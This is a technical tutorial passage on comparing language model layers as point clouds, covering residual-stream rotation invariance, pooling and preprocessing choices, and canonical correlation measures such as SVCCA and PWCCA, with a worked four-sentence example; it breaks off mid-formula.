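# Comparing the layers of a language model as point clouds: similarity measures and how to read them

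## What it means to compare two layers

Representational similarity measures are statistics for comparing the internal states of neural networks. To apply one to a language model, a researcher takes a sample of sentences and records the list of numbers that the model computes for each sentence at some intermediate step. The researcher repeats this at another step, or in another model, and measures how similarly the two recordings arrange the sentences. The arrangements are similar if sentences that are close together in one are also close together in the other. These comparisons provide evidence about whether separately trained models organise text in similar ways, and about where in a model grammar and meaning shape that organisation.

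### From sentences to point clouds

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from a token's current vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, known as the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's first vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, can add information from earlier tokens to a later token's vector. A residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

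If we feed the model $n$ sentences and keep one vector of $d$ numbers per sentence from one layer, we get a table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. (A sentence has several tokens and so several vectors. A pooling rule, such as taking the average or keeping only the last token's vector, reduces them to one.) Each row also gives the coordinates of a point in $d$-dimensional space, so the table is a point cloud with one point per sentence. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as such a table, and a similarity measure as a function that takes two tables with the same $n$ inputs as rows and returns a single number.

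### Why the coordinates do not line up

We often can't correlate each column of one table with the same-numbered column of the other, because the tables have different numbers of columns. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019) compared several text models of the late 2010s, including BERT and ELMo. BERT has 768 dimensions and ELMo has 1,024, so column 900 of ELMo's table has no counterpart in BERT's.

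Equal widths would not help much, because the numbering of the columns is close to arbitrary. The reason is a short piece of algebra, which *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out and credits to Ashkboos and colleagues. Write one processing block as

$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x),$$

where $x$ is the current vector, the two $W$ are tables of weights and $\sigma$ is some nonlinear operation. Choose any rotation $Q$, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Replace $x$ by $Qx$, and correct the weights to match: $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ on the way in, $QW_{\text{out}}$ on the way out. The block now computes

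$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx) = Q\,F(x).$$

The rotation cancels before the nonlinear step and is applied again after it. Adding the result to the residual stream gives $Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))$, which is the old sum rotated. If we correct every block this way, along with the model's first and last steps, the model's behaviour stays the same while every number in the residual stream changes. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a complete language model and its rotated copy give the same outputs for any input.

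The one known exception to the algebra is LayerNorm, a normalisation step in many transformers. It subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, and this operation depends on the choice of axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a model without that subtraction and then rotated the trained model at random. The damage was tiny, well below the difference that a new random initialisation makes.

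In the same work, however, the researchers found that some coordinates stand out, which shouldn't happen if the axes are truly arbitrary. In a model with 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that took extreme values. The researchers tentatively attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. When they trained models with random rotations built in, the models learned just as well and the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream. The standout coordinates therefore seem to be a by-product of training, and a researcher can't use them to work out which coordinate to look at in another model.

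Two layers of the same model are easier to compare because they share one residual stream. Coordinate 7 at layer 10 and coordinate 7 at layer 30 are the same coordinate of one running sum. But a layer can add its result along any direction, and Elhage and colleagues (2021) saw hints that some components erase information that earlier ones added. So the coordinate may not hold the same information at both depths.

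Comparing the relations between points in each layer avoids these problems. Laakso and Cottrell proposed this approach in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), in reply to a philosophical objection from Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had argued that nobody could tell whether two networks share a space of meanings without first knowing that their dimensions mean the same. They answered that two networks can share such a space even if their dimensions differ in meaning and number, so long as the points keep the same distances from one another. Neuroscientists had a similar difficulty matching brain-scan channels to the units of a computer model, and Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini avoided it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) by comparing tables of pairwise dissimilarities.

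### Pairing, and what gets compared with what

Once we drop the match between columns, the comparison depends entirely on the match between rows. This match, called a pairing, determines which point in one cloud corresponds to which point in the other. Reordering the rows doesn't affect the comparison as long as both tables are reordered in the same way. Otherwise, the wrong points are paired and the comparison is meaningless.

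The simplest design runs the same sentences through two layers, or through two models, and pairs each sentence's representation in one with its representation in the other. Abnar and colleagues compared the first and last layers of BERT this way, using the text of a *Harry Potter* chapter. The inputs can also be single words in context. For example, *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) follows the same tokens from layer to layer and checks whether their neighbours change.

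A different design holds the layer fixed and changes the sentences. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, start from a list of English sentences such as "We must carefully observe the rules". They give each one a paraphrase ("The rules must be followed with care"), translations into six languages, and a syntax twin, which has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning ("We can barely see the stars"). The originals form one cloud and the paraphrases, for example, form another, both from the same layer of the same model. The comparison tests whether the paraphrases are arranged relative to one another in the same way as the originals, which doesn't require a sentence to lie near its own paraphrase. If the arrangements match, the layer places sentences by something that paraphrasing preserves, and meaning is the obvious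 candidate.

Matched sentences are not always available. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) compares coordinated sentences with subordinated counterparts, but it does not compare ambiguous sentences with unambiguous counterparts because their vocabularies differ too much to pair them naturally.

Finally, a researcher can compare a layer with a reference geometry, a table of distances or similarities that comes from a description of the sentences rather than from a model. Row $i$ of the layer's table pairs with row $i$ of the reference table. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained models on toy languages whose rules the researchers had written, so they knew the hidden semantic class of every input. They built an ideal table in which only the semantic classes affect how similar two inputs are, and a rival table in which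 two inputs have similarity 1 if the same output label follows them and 0 otherwise. Then they tested which table the model's last layer resembled more. Neuroscientists had long made similar comparisons, and the review *Representational geometry* lists stimulus descriptions and conceptual models among the things one can compare with a brain region.

### Four sentences in two layers

Suppose we describe two events, a dog chasing a cat and a nurse reading a letter, in both the active and the passive voice, which gives four sentences. Two layers, X and Y, each represent a sentence as a point in two dimensions. In both layers, the first coordinate depends on the event and the second on the voice.

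| Sentence | Event | Voice | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat | dog | active | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| The cat was chased by the dog | dog | passive | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| The nurse read the letter | nurse | active | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| The letter was read by the nurse | nurse | passive | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

In layer X, the two active sentences lie 2 units apart, while the active and passive versions of the dog sentence lie 4 apart. Each sentence's nearest neighbour is in the same voice, so X groups the sentences by voice. In layer Y, these distances are swapped, and each sentence's nearest neighbour describes the same event, so Y groups the sentences by event.

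This difference would disappear without the pairing. Both clouds are the corners of a 2 by 4 rectangle, and swapping the two coordinates of every point in X gives exactly the four points of Y. But the swap puts the passive dog sentence where Y has the active nurse sentence, and the active nurse sentence where Y has the passive dog sentence. No rotation or reflection can move every sentence in X to its position in Y, because rotations and reflections preserve distances, and the distances between the sentences differ in X and Y.

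### What a measure ignores

An invariance of a measure is a change to a cloud that doesn't affect the measure's score. In the notation of Klabunde and colleagues, a measure $m$ is invariant to a family of changes if $m(\varphi(A), \varphi'(B)) = m(A, B)$ for all clouds $A$ and $B$ and all changes $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ in the family. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which differences between clouds to ignore. Four families of changes matter most.

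| Change to the table $A$ | Formula | What it keeps | What an invariant measure ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | add the same vector $b$ to every row | distances between points | where the cloud sits relative to the origin, including any component that all sentences share |
| Rotation (with reflection and renumbering of columns) | $AQ$, with $Q^\top Q = I$ | distances and angles | which coordinate carries which information |
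| Uniform scaling | $cA$, with $c > 0$ | angles and ratios of distances | the overall size of the vectors |
| Any invertible linear map | $AM$, with $M$ invertible | whatever a linear classifier can read | which contrasts between sentences are large and which are small |

A similarity measure can hardly do without rotation invariance, given the algebra of the residual stream. Rotation invariance would be wrong only where the axes have a fixed meaning, as in the word vectors Klabunde and colleagues mention, which are built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Acevedo and colleagues write that neurons in an ordinary language model layer have "no predefined or architectural role".

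The main disagreement is over whether a measure should ignore invertible linear maps. In the example of the four sentences, doubling the first coordinate of X and halving the second gives Y, and each point keeps its label. A measure that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore treat X and Y as the same layer. If a measure ignores only translation, rotation and uniform scaling, it can distinguish a layer that groups the sentences by voice from one that groups them by event.

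In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that the size of a direction carries information, though they also give a case for ignoring maps that stretch some directions more than others, since the next layer could undo the stretching through its own weights and produce the same output. They point out that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar dominant directions, which would be a strange coincidence if size were meaningless. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, but normalisation in transformers is another reason to treat stretching as a real difference. It divides each vector by a measure of its length. Rotating a cloud doesn't change those lengths, and uniform scaling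 divides out, but stretching one direction changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, and in general no fixed correction to the weights can undo that.

They also prove a result that is a problem for small samples. Suppose a cloud has at least as many dimensions as points, and no point is a linear combination of the others. An invertible linear map can then carry it onto any other such cloud with the same number of dimensions, so every measure that is unchanged by these maps gives all of them the same score. Having more dimensions than points is common with language models. Acevedo and colleagues had about 2,000 sentences, and the residual stream of a large model can have several times that many dimensions.

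A measure that is unchanged by rotation and by separate rescaling of each coordinate is also unchanged by every invertible linear map, because any such map can be broken down into a rotation, a rescaling of the separate coordinates and another rotation. Kornblith and colleagues recommend measures that are unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling, but not by every invertible linear map. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is unchanged by all of these maps, while the measures that compare pairwise distances or nearest neighbours mostly fit the recommendation.

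### How this differs from training a probe

The more familiar way to study a layer is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the sentences from the layer's vectors. The researcher picks the property, labels the sentences and checks the probe's accuracy. Acevedo and colleagues did this alongside their geometric comparisons, using a linear classifier to predict a sentence's sequence of parts of speech. The classifier was right 85% of the time at the best layer of DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model.

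A probe shows that a property can be read from a layer, but it doesn't show how much that property affects which points are close together. In the four-sentence example, the sign of the first coordinate gives the event and the sign of the second gives the voice. Probes for the two properties would score 100% at both layers, so they would miss the only difference between X and Y. Even if we shrank the voice coordinate to a hundredth of its size, a linear classifier could still separate active from passive sentences, although voice would then have almost no effect on which sentences are neighbours.

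Comparing two clouds requires a pairing between their points, but no labels or training. A high score between two layers does not identify what their shared arrangement reflects. It could be meaning, word order, or sentence length, and to narrow it down a researcher has to control the sentences or use a reference geometry.

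## Turning sentences into a point cloud

A researcher builds a cloud in six steps: choose the sentences, run the model, choose where in the model to read the activations, reduce each sentence to one vector, preprocess the vectors, and compute the distances between them. Every step can change the similarity score, so two studies of the same pair of models can report quite different scores.

### The sample of sentences

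Part of a cloud's arrangement comes from the wording of the sentences. At layer 0, before any processing, a token's vector depends only on which token it is and, in some models, on its position. Two sentences that share most of their words therefore start out close together even if they mean different things. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) fed the same English text to DeepSeek-V3 and to Llama3-8b, a model about an eightieth of its size. The clouds from the two models' first layers matched closely, which the researchers attribute to similar word vectors. When they compared English sentences with their Italian translations, which use different words, the earliest layers matched poorly.

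Even when each sentence is paired with a paraphrase, shared words can still affect the comparison. If two original sentences and their paraphrases all contain "rules", that word alone can make the originals neighbours in one cloud and the paraphrases neighbours in the other. Acevedo and colleagues (2026) limited the problem by keeping only paraphrases whose word overlap with the original was below 0.65. Their syntax twins had an average overlap of 0.1.

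Averaged layer-0 vectors give a baseline for how much the words alone explain. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) uses this baseline when predicting brain activity, and it can also serve for comparisons between clouds. If a middle layer scores no higher than layer 0, shared vocabulary may explain the whole score.

Sentence length also affects the cloud. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, estimated the intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent ways in which the points vary) of clouds from six models. It largely followed input length, and was highest for 100-word passages, lower for 18-word sentences and lowest for sentences of 8 to 13 words. Length can also create agreement between two clouds. Long sentences tend to have long translations, so if a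 sentence's position in the cloud depends partly on its length, length will affect the clouds for both languages in similar ways. Using a narrow range of lengths reduces this risk. The translation study used sentences of 40 to 80 tokens, and the study of paraphrases and syntax twins used sentences of 6 to 10 words.

The last word of each sentence can affect the shape of the whole cloud. In two of the three datasets that Baroni and colleagues built, every sentence ended in a present participle, such as "waiting". In the third, which was about ambiguity, sentences ended in a mix of nouns, adverbs and adjectives. There, the intrinsic dimension drifted downwards through the layers for both ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, and the researchers suspect that the decline reflects the dataset rather than the ambiguity.

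The corpus also affects how similar two models look. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found a strong correlation between a word's frequency and how similarly different models represent it. So the same two models would probably get a higher similarity score on everyday prose than on technical text.

An artificial corpus can repeat the same grammatical patterns far more often than a sample from novels would. The 2,098 original sentences in the study of syntax twins follow just 96 sequences of parts of speech, with about 22 sentences per sequence on average. Every sentence therefore has many potential neighbours with the same grammar. This makes the effect of syntax easier to detect, but the scores may not carry over to ordinary text.

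### Where to read

Researchers usually read the token vectors from the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues chose it so they could compare six models without having to account for differences in how the models' layers work internally.

Since the residual stream is a running sum, the vectors at layer 11 are the vectors at layer 10 plus whatever layer 11 adds. If that addition is small, the two clouds will be similar almost by construction. A researcher could instead record only what each layer adds, but this would leave out the rest of the state that the next layer receives.

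### From many tokens to one vector

At one layer, a sentence of $T$ tokens has vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one per token, each with $d$ numbers. There are four common ways to pool them.

| Pooling rule | Resulting vector | What happens to word order |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $h_T$, with $d$ numbers | kept only as far as the model has moved it into the last token |
| Average of the last $N$ tokens | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=T-N+1}^{T} h_t$, with $d$ numbers | positions discarded, apart from what each token's vector has absorbed from its context |
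| Concatenation of the last $N$ tokens | $(h_{T-N+1}, \dots, h_T)$, with $Nd$ numbers | kept in full |
| Maximum | the largest value in each coordinate, with $d$ numbers | positions discarded, as with the average |

"The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same average vector at layer 0 because they contain the same words, but their concatenated vectors differ. In deeper layers the averages also differ, because the model has added information from the preceding words, giving "dog" a different vector in each sentence.

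For concatenated vectors, the squared distance between two sentences $x$ and $y$ is a sum over positions,

$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = \sum_{t} \lVert x_t - y_t\rVert^2 .$$

Concatenation therefore places two sentences close together if they have similar tokens in the same positions, which favours sentences with the same grammatical pattern. Acevedo and colleagues (2026) found that switching from concatenation to averaging lowered the similarity between sentences and their syntax twins at every depth. On a scale where 0 means unrelated clouds, the similarity stayed above 0.7 with concatenation but only above 0.4 with averaging. Averaging raised the similarity between paraphrases. A claim that a layer encodes syntax more strongly than meaning can thus depend on the pooling rule.

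Concatenation also requires the same number of tokens from every sentence, so that number can't exceed the length of the shortest sentence. In that study, the limit was six tokens for the syntax comparison and three for the paraphrases.

One reason to use the last token is that, in models that read from left to right, only that token can draw on the entire sentence. But the model also uses it to predict the next word, so its vector may reflect what comes next as much as what the sentence means. Information from earlier tokens also takes many layers to reach it. Acevedo and colleagues (2025) found that in DeepSeek-V3's very first layers, the last token's cloud was uninformative about the token just five places earlier. Tokens became most informative about one another at roughly 60% to 90% of the model's depth.

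Final punctuation causes a further problem. If every sentence ends in a full stop, all the last-token vectors at layer 0 are the same or nearly the same, and the cloud collapses towards a point. If some sentences end in a full stop and others in a full stop followed by a quotation mark, the cloud splits into two groups. A translation usually keeps the original punctuation, so the English and Italian clouds would split in the same way and look similar because of punctuation rather than meaning. Acevedo and colleagues (2025) therefore dropped the last two tokens of every sentence.

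Taking the maximum of each coordinate preserves signals that appear in only a few tokens, which an average would dilute, but *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that it is more sensitive to outliers. The maximum also depends on the choice of axes, which is close to arbitrary. If we rotate the residual stream, the last token, the average and the concatenation rotate with it, so distances stay the same, but distances between the maximum vectors can change.

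### The test on translations

Acevedo and colleagues (2025) compared three of these rules on English sentences from novels and their Italian translations. They ran both versions through DeepSeek-V3 and, at each layer, measured how well the English cloud predicts the Italian one. Their measure, information imbalance, is near 0 if each sentence's nearest neighbour in English is also close to it in Italian, and near 1 if that neighbour is no closer than a random sentence.

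Vectors built from many tokens predicted the translations much better than the last token alone did, and averages gave the best scores. In the deep layers, each increase in the number of averaged tokens improved the prediction. Concatenating more tokens did not improve it as steadily, and in the early layers it did not help at all.

The researchers repeated the comparison with mutual nearest neighbours, which measures the average share of a sentence's nearest neighbours that are the same in both clouds. At the best layer, the share was about 0.1 for the last token, 0.2 for 20 concatenated tokens and 0.4 for 20 averaged tokens. Changing the pooling rule therefore changed the score by a factor of about four, with the same model and sentences.

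A third measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two clouds' tables of pairwise inner products. Its results differed from those of the other two measures only for concatenated tokens in the first layers, where CKA similarity was very high and the other two were low. The researchers suspect that the high score is an artefact of the number of dimensions, which is 143,360 for a concatenation of 20 tokens in DeepSeek-V3.

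They conclude that information about meaning is spread across many tokens, and that averaging helps by discarding token positions, which matter little for meaning. I am more confident in the first conclusion than in a general recommendation to average.

English and Italian order their words differently, so any rule that ignores order has an advantage in this test, and the syntax twins gave the opposite result. The last token may also have been at a disadvantage because, without punctuation, it was usually part of an ordinary word, and its vector could depend heavily on which word that was.

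Other tests give mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which studies descriptions of colours, found that averaging and taking the maximum behaved alike, while last-token vectors could be unstable. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that pooling the last 5 or 10 tokens was often as good as using the last token alone on one dataset, but often worse on another. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* looked for environmental, social and governance themes in text, and found that the last token worked best for environmental themes and the maximum for social and governance themes. The last two studies test whether a layer's vectors reveal a given property, not which sentences are neighbours, so they don't contradict the result on translations.

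### How one coordinate can fix every distance

In layer Y of the four-sentence example, each sentence's nearest neighbour describes the same event. We now add a third coordinate equal to 20 times the number of words in the sentence.

| Sentence | Words | Layer Y with a third coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat | 5 | (2, 1, 100) |
| The cat was chased by the dog | 7 | (2, −1, 140) |
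| The nurse read the letter | 5 | (−2, 1, 100) |
| The letter was read by the nurse | 7 | (−2, −1, 140) |

The distance between the two dog sentences has grown from 2 to $\sqrt{2^2 + 40^2} \approx 40.05$, while the two active sentences are still 4 apart. Although the first two coordinates have not changed, each sentence's nearest neighbour is now the one with the same number of words.

The third coordinate also affects cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

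$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

All four vectors now point almost along the third axis, so every pair has a cosine above 0.999. Researchers call this anisotropy and often measure it by the average cosine between random pairs. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits the sum in the cosine formula into each coordinate's contribution and shows that a few "rogue dimensions" account for most of the total.

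In a cloud that spreads evenly in all directions, the cosine between two random points averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.04 in 768 dimensions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that typical transformers have average cosines well outside the range such a cloud would produce. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured 19 models. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was the most extreme, with an average cosine of 0.996 and 41% of its variance in a single coordinate. Qwen2.5-7B, a newer and much larger model, had an average cosine of 0.572 and 15% of its variance in one coordinate.

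A shared direction and a dominant coordinate can occur separately. E5-large, a model trained to produce vectors for search, had an average cosine of 0.696 in Parupudi's measurements, but its largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance. Its vectors have a large component in common, and the differences between them are spread over many coordinates. Our example has both problems, because the third coordinate has a large average, 120, and varies far more than the other two.

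### Centring, scaling and clipping

Centring subtracts the average of the cloud from every point. In the example, the third coordinate becomes −20 or 20. This removes the shared direction but doesn't change the distances between points, so the sentences still group by length.

Whether centring matters depends on what the measure compares.

| What the measure compares | Does it ignore a common shift? |
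|---|---|
| Plain distances, or neighbours found from them | Yes, the shift cancels when we subtract one point from another |
| Canonical correlations, or centred tables of inner products, as in CKA | Yes, the calculation includes centring |
| Cosines, or neighbours found from them | No |
| Distances between vectors scaled to unit length | No |

The last two rows are the same case. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so distances and cosines give the same neighbours.

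Scaling to unit length divides each vector by its own length, so that a sentence doesn't count as distant just because its vector is large. A common shift changes those lengths, so removing it before scaling can change which sentences are neighbours. If we scale the four vectors without centring them, the two dog sentences are 0.018 apart and the two active sentences 0.040 apart, so the sentences group by event. If we centre first, the two dog sentences are 1.99 apart and the two active sentences 0.20 apart, so they group by length.

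Scaling without centring happens to recover the events here because the shift and the differences in length lie along the same axis. When a shift is large, scaling nearly erases the differences between points along the direction of the shift. In another layer, those could be the differences a researcher wants to study, and centring after scaling can't restore them.

A shift common to all vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged, but it can change those distances if the vectors are scaled to unit length before the shift is subtracted. This applies to the distance-based measure of Acevedo and colleagues (2026), which uses unit-length vectors. They write that the measure, unlike cosine, is unaffected by a common shift, but this holds only if the researcher subtracts the shift before scaling. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also scales vectors to unit length and centres the table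 of inner products afterwards, so even its CKA scores can depend on the original shift. The order of these steps deserves attention because Bangachev and colleagues found that centring and normalisation consistently improved the alignment between models.

Neither step reliably fixes a dominant coordinate. Parupudi tested how well cosine similarity agreed with labels for sentence pairs, such as human ratings of their similarity. On the nine models with the most dominant coordinates, the average rank correlation was 0.324. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised it to 0.417, while removing ten random directions barely reduced the advantage that other metrics had over cosine. On the ten models without a dominant coordinate, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information. These results come from a single-author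 preprint and concern pairs of sentences within one cloud, but a measure that compares two clouds starts from the same distances.

Clipping is a gentler remedy. Acevedo and colleagues (2026) raise the lowest 5% of activation values to the 0.05 quantile and lower the highest 5% to the 0.95 quantile. Suppose our layer had a thousand more coordinates with ordinary values, and the 0.95 quantile of the whole table were 2. Clipping would lower both 100 and 140 to 2, so the third coordinate would no longer affect any distance. This works only if the quantiles come from the whole table. Computing them separately for each coordinate would trim only the third coordinate's own extremes, and it would still dominate the distances.

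Clipping acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the axes. Rotating the vectors before clipping can therefore change the result, even if the similarity measure itself is unaffected by rotations. The order of the steps also varies. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes scaling vectors to unit length before clipping them, which can make their lengths unequal again.

Some choices matter little. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) divides all distances in a cloud by their 90th percentile to put two models on a common scale. Using the 50th, 75th or 95th percentile instead left the results nearly unchanged.

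### Distances and ties

Measures based on neighbours use only the order of the distances, so ties can affect the score. Many models store their activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 distinct values between 1 and 2. In a sample of 2,000 sentences, each sentence has 1,999 distances to the others. If we computed these distances in bfloat16 and they all fell between 1 and 2, about 16 would share each value on average.

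A program that breaks ties by row number would tend to choose the same rows in both clouds. Because the rows are paired, the clouds would appear to share neighbours that neither really has. Breaking ties at random avoids this. Acevedo and colleagues (2026) convert the activations to 32-bit numbers before computing distances, and the extra digits separate the tied values in an essentially random order. The conversion can't separate identical points, such as the layer-0 vectors of a shared full stop, so the program has to order those at random.

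## Canonical correlation: comparing clouds up to a linear map

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each cloud, along which the sentences' positions correlate. Harold Hotelling introduced it in 1936 as a general statistical method, and *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the layers of neural networks. Applying an invertible linear map to either cloud doesn't change the result, so CCA ignores the size of the contrasts between sentences. Its best-known variants are meant to restore some of that information.

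### How CCA works

Take two clouds $A$ and $B$, with the same $n$ sentences as rows and with $d_A$ and $d_B$ columns.

1. Centre both clouds.
2. Choose a direction $w$ in the first cloud and a direction $s$ in the second. Projecting the sentences onto these directions gives two lists of $n$ numbers, $Aw$ and $Bs$. Adjust both directions until the lists correlate as strongly as possible:
$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,s} \frac{\langle Aw, Bs\rangle}{\lVert Aw\rVert\,\lVert Bs\rVert}.$$
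3. Find the next pair of directions in the same way, but require each new list to be uncorrelated with the earlier lists from the same cloud. Continue until the narrower cloud runs out of directions.
4. Average the correlations. Some researchers average their squares instead.

No trial and error is necessary, because the problem has an exact solution, which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out. Let $\Sigma_{AA}$ and $\Sigma_{BB}$ be the covariance tables of the two clouds, and $\Sigma_{AB}$ the table of covariances between the columns of $A$ and those of $B$. The canonical correlations are the singular values of

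$$M = \Sigma_{AA}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{AB}\,\Sigma_{BB}^{-1/2},$$

that is, the factors by which $M$ stretches space along its main directions. Multiplying by $\Sigma_{AA}^{-1/2}$ whitens the first cloud, which means rescaling it until it varies equally in every direction. We can also whiten the clouds first, as $Q_A = A(A^\top A)^{-1/2}$ and $Q_B = B(B^\top B)^{-1/2}$, and then $M$ is simply $Q_A^\top Q_B$.

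The clouds in the four-sentence example are already centred. The vector $e = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ records the event each sentence describes, and $v = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ records its voice. Layer X has the columns $e$ and $2v$, and layer Y has the columns $2e$ and $v$. Whitening scales every column to length 1, which leaves $e/2$ and $v/2$ in both layers. The whitened clouds are identical, so $M$ is the identity matrix and both canonical correlations are 1, even though X groups the sentences by voice and Y groups them by event.

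### Reading the score

A score of 1 means every direction in the narrower cloud is an exact linear function of the other cloud, at least on this sample. If the two clouds have the same number of independent directions, a linear classifier can recover the same properties from both. We can't infer from the score which sentences are neighbours. If one cloud is wider, it may contain much that the narrower one lacks, because the score averages only over the narrower cloud's directions.

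A low score can also mislead, because CCA gives directions in which the points barely vary as much weight as directions in which they vary a lot. Suppose we had several thousand sentences, each with two coordinates per layer as in X and Y, and added eight coordinates of independent noise to each layer, a thousandth the size of the original two. The distances between sentences would hardly change, but the score would fall from 1 to about 0.2, because CCA would now average two correlations near 1 and eight near 0.

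Kornblith and colleagues found a case in which the sizes that CCA ignores were informative. They trained ten transformers to translate English into German, identical except for their random starting weights. For each layer of one model, they checked whether a measure rated the corresponding layer of another model as the most similar. They tested this just before and just after a step that multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The rescaling raised the accuracy of linear CKA, which responds to size, from 78.6% to 95.6%. The accuracy of mean CCA was 85.3% both times, because the rescaling can't affect it.

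On residual stream vectors from these models, CCA's mean squared canonical correlation still identified the right layer 95.2% of the time, compared with 73.6% for linear CKA. Ignoring size therefore does little harm when the task is to recognise a layer, but it matters more when the question is which property of the sentences dominates their arrangement.

### Giving less weight to weak directions

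Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) removes each cloud's low-variance directions before comparing the clouds. It finds the direction in which a cloud varies most, then the most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on, until the directions account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. It then runs CCA on the directions it kept. Raghu and colleagues argue that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. They found that 25 directions chosen by SVCCA from a 512-unit layer of an image classifier gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer.

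The SVCCA score can depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose voice accounts for 80% of the variance in layer X, and event accounts for 80% in layer Y. If we keep 80% of the variance, only voice remains in X and only event in Y, and the score is 0 because the two are uncorrelated in this sample. If we keep 99%, both directions remain in both layers and the score is 1. The score changes more gradually for clouds with hundreds of directions, but a study that reports an SVCCA score still needs to report the threshold.

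A dominant coordinate can also account for all the variance that a cut is set to keep. When we added 20 times the word count to layer Y in the previous section, 99.01% of the variance ended up along one direction, which separates long sentences from short ones. The usual 99% cut would keep only that direction and discard the event.

Morcos and colleagues proposed weights in place of a cut. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of it, in image classifiers and in recurrent networks trained on text. Many of the canonical correlations went on changing after the model's performance had levelled off, and they concluded that the directions involved were probably noise. Their measure, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives each correlation a weight that reflects how much of the first cloud it accounts for:

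$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, a_j\rangle|,$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th list of projections from cloud $A$, scaled to length 1, and $a_j$ is the $j$-th column of $A$. In a test with artificial data, adding noise dimensions sharply lowered the plain average but barely affected PWCCA, while SVCCA fell in between.

PWCCA can't distinguish X from Y, because both canonical correlations are 1 and so is any weighted average of them. Now suppose a layer Z has two coordinates of equal size, one for voice and the other for a property unrelated to both voice and event. The canonical correlations between X and Z are 1 (voice) and 0, so their plain average is 0.5. Weights from X count voice twice as much as event, which gives a score of 0.67, while weights from Z count the two directions equally, which gives 0.5. PWCCA therefore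 depends on which cloud supplies the weights.

The score also depends on the choice of axes, because the sum of absolute values in $\alpha_i$ can change when we rotate the cloud. This is a drawback for the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations removes this dependence. The formula then reduces to ordinary linear regression and gives the share of variance in $A$ that a linear prediction from $B$ explains, so it is still asymmetric. For X predicted from Z, the share is 0.8.

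Researchers have used SVCCA to compare language models with part-of-speech taggers, and PWCCA to compare text models trained on different objectives.

### Too few sentences

With a small sample, CCA finds perfect correlations between clouds that have nothing to do with each other. A centred list of $n$ numbers must sum to zero, so all such lists lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. The projections of $A$ fill a $d_A$-dimensional part of that space, and the projections of $B$ fill a $d_B$-dimensional part (assuming that no column is redundant). If $d_A + d_B$ exceeds $n-1$, the two parts must overlap, just as two planes through the origin of ordinary space must share a line. Any list in the overlap is a projection of both clouds, and its correlation is 1. At least

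$$d_A + d_B - (n-1)$$

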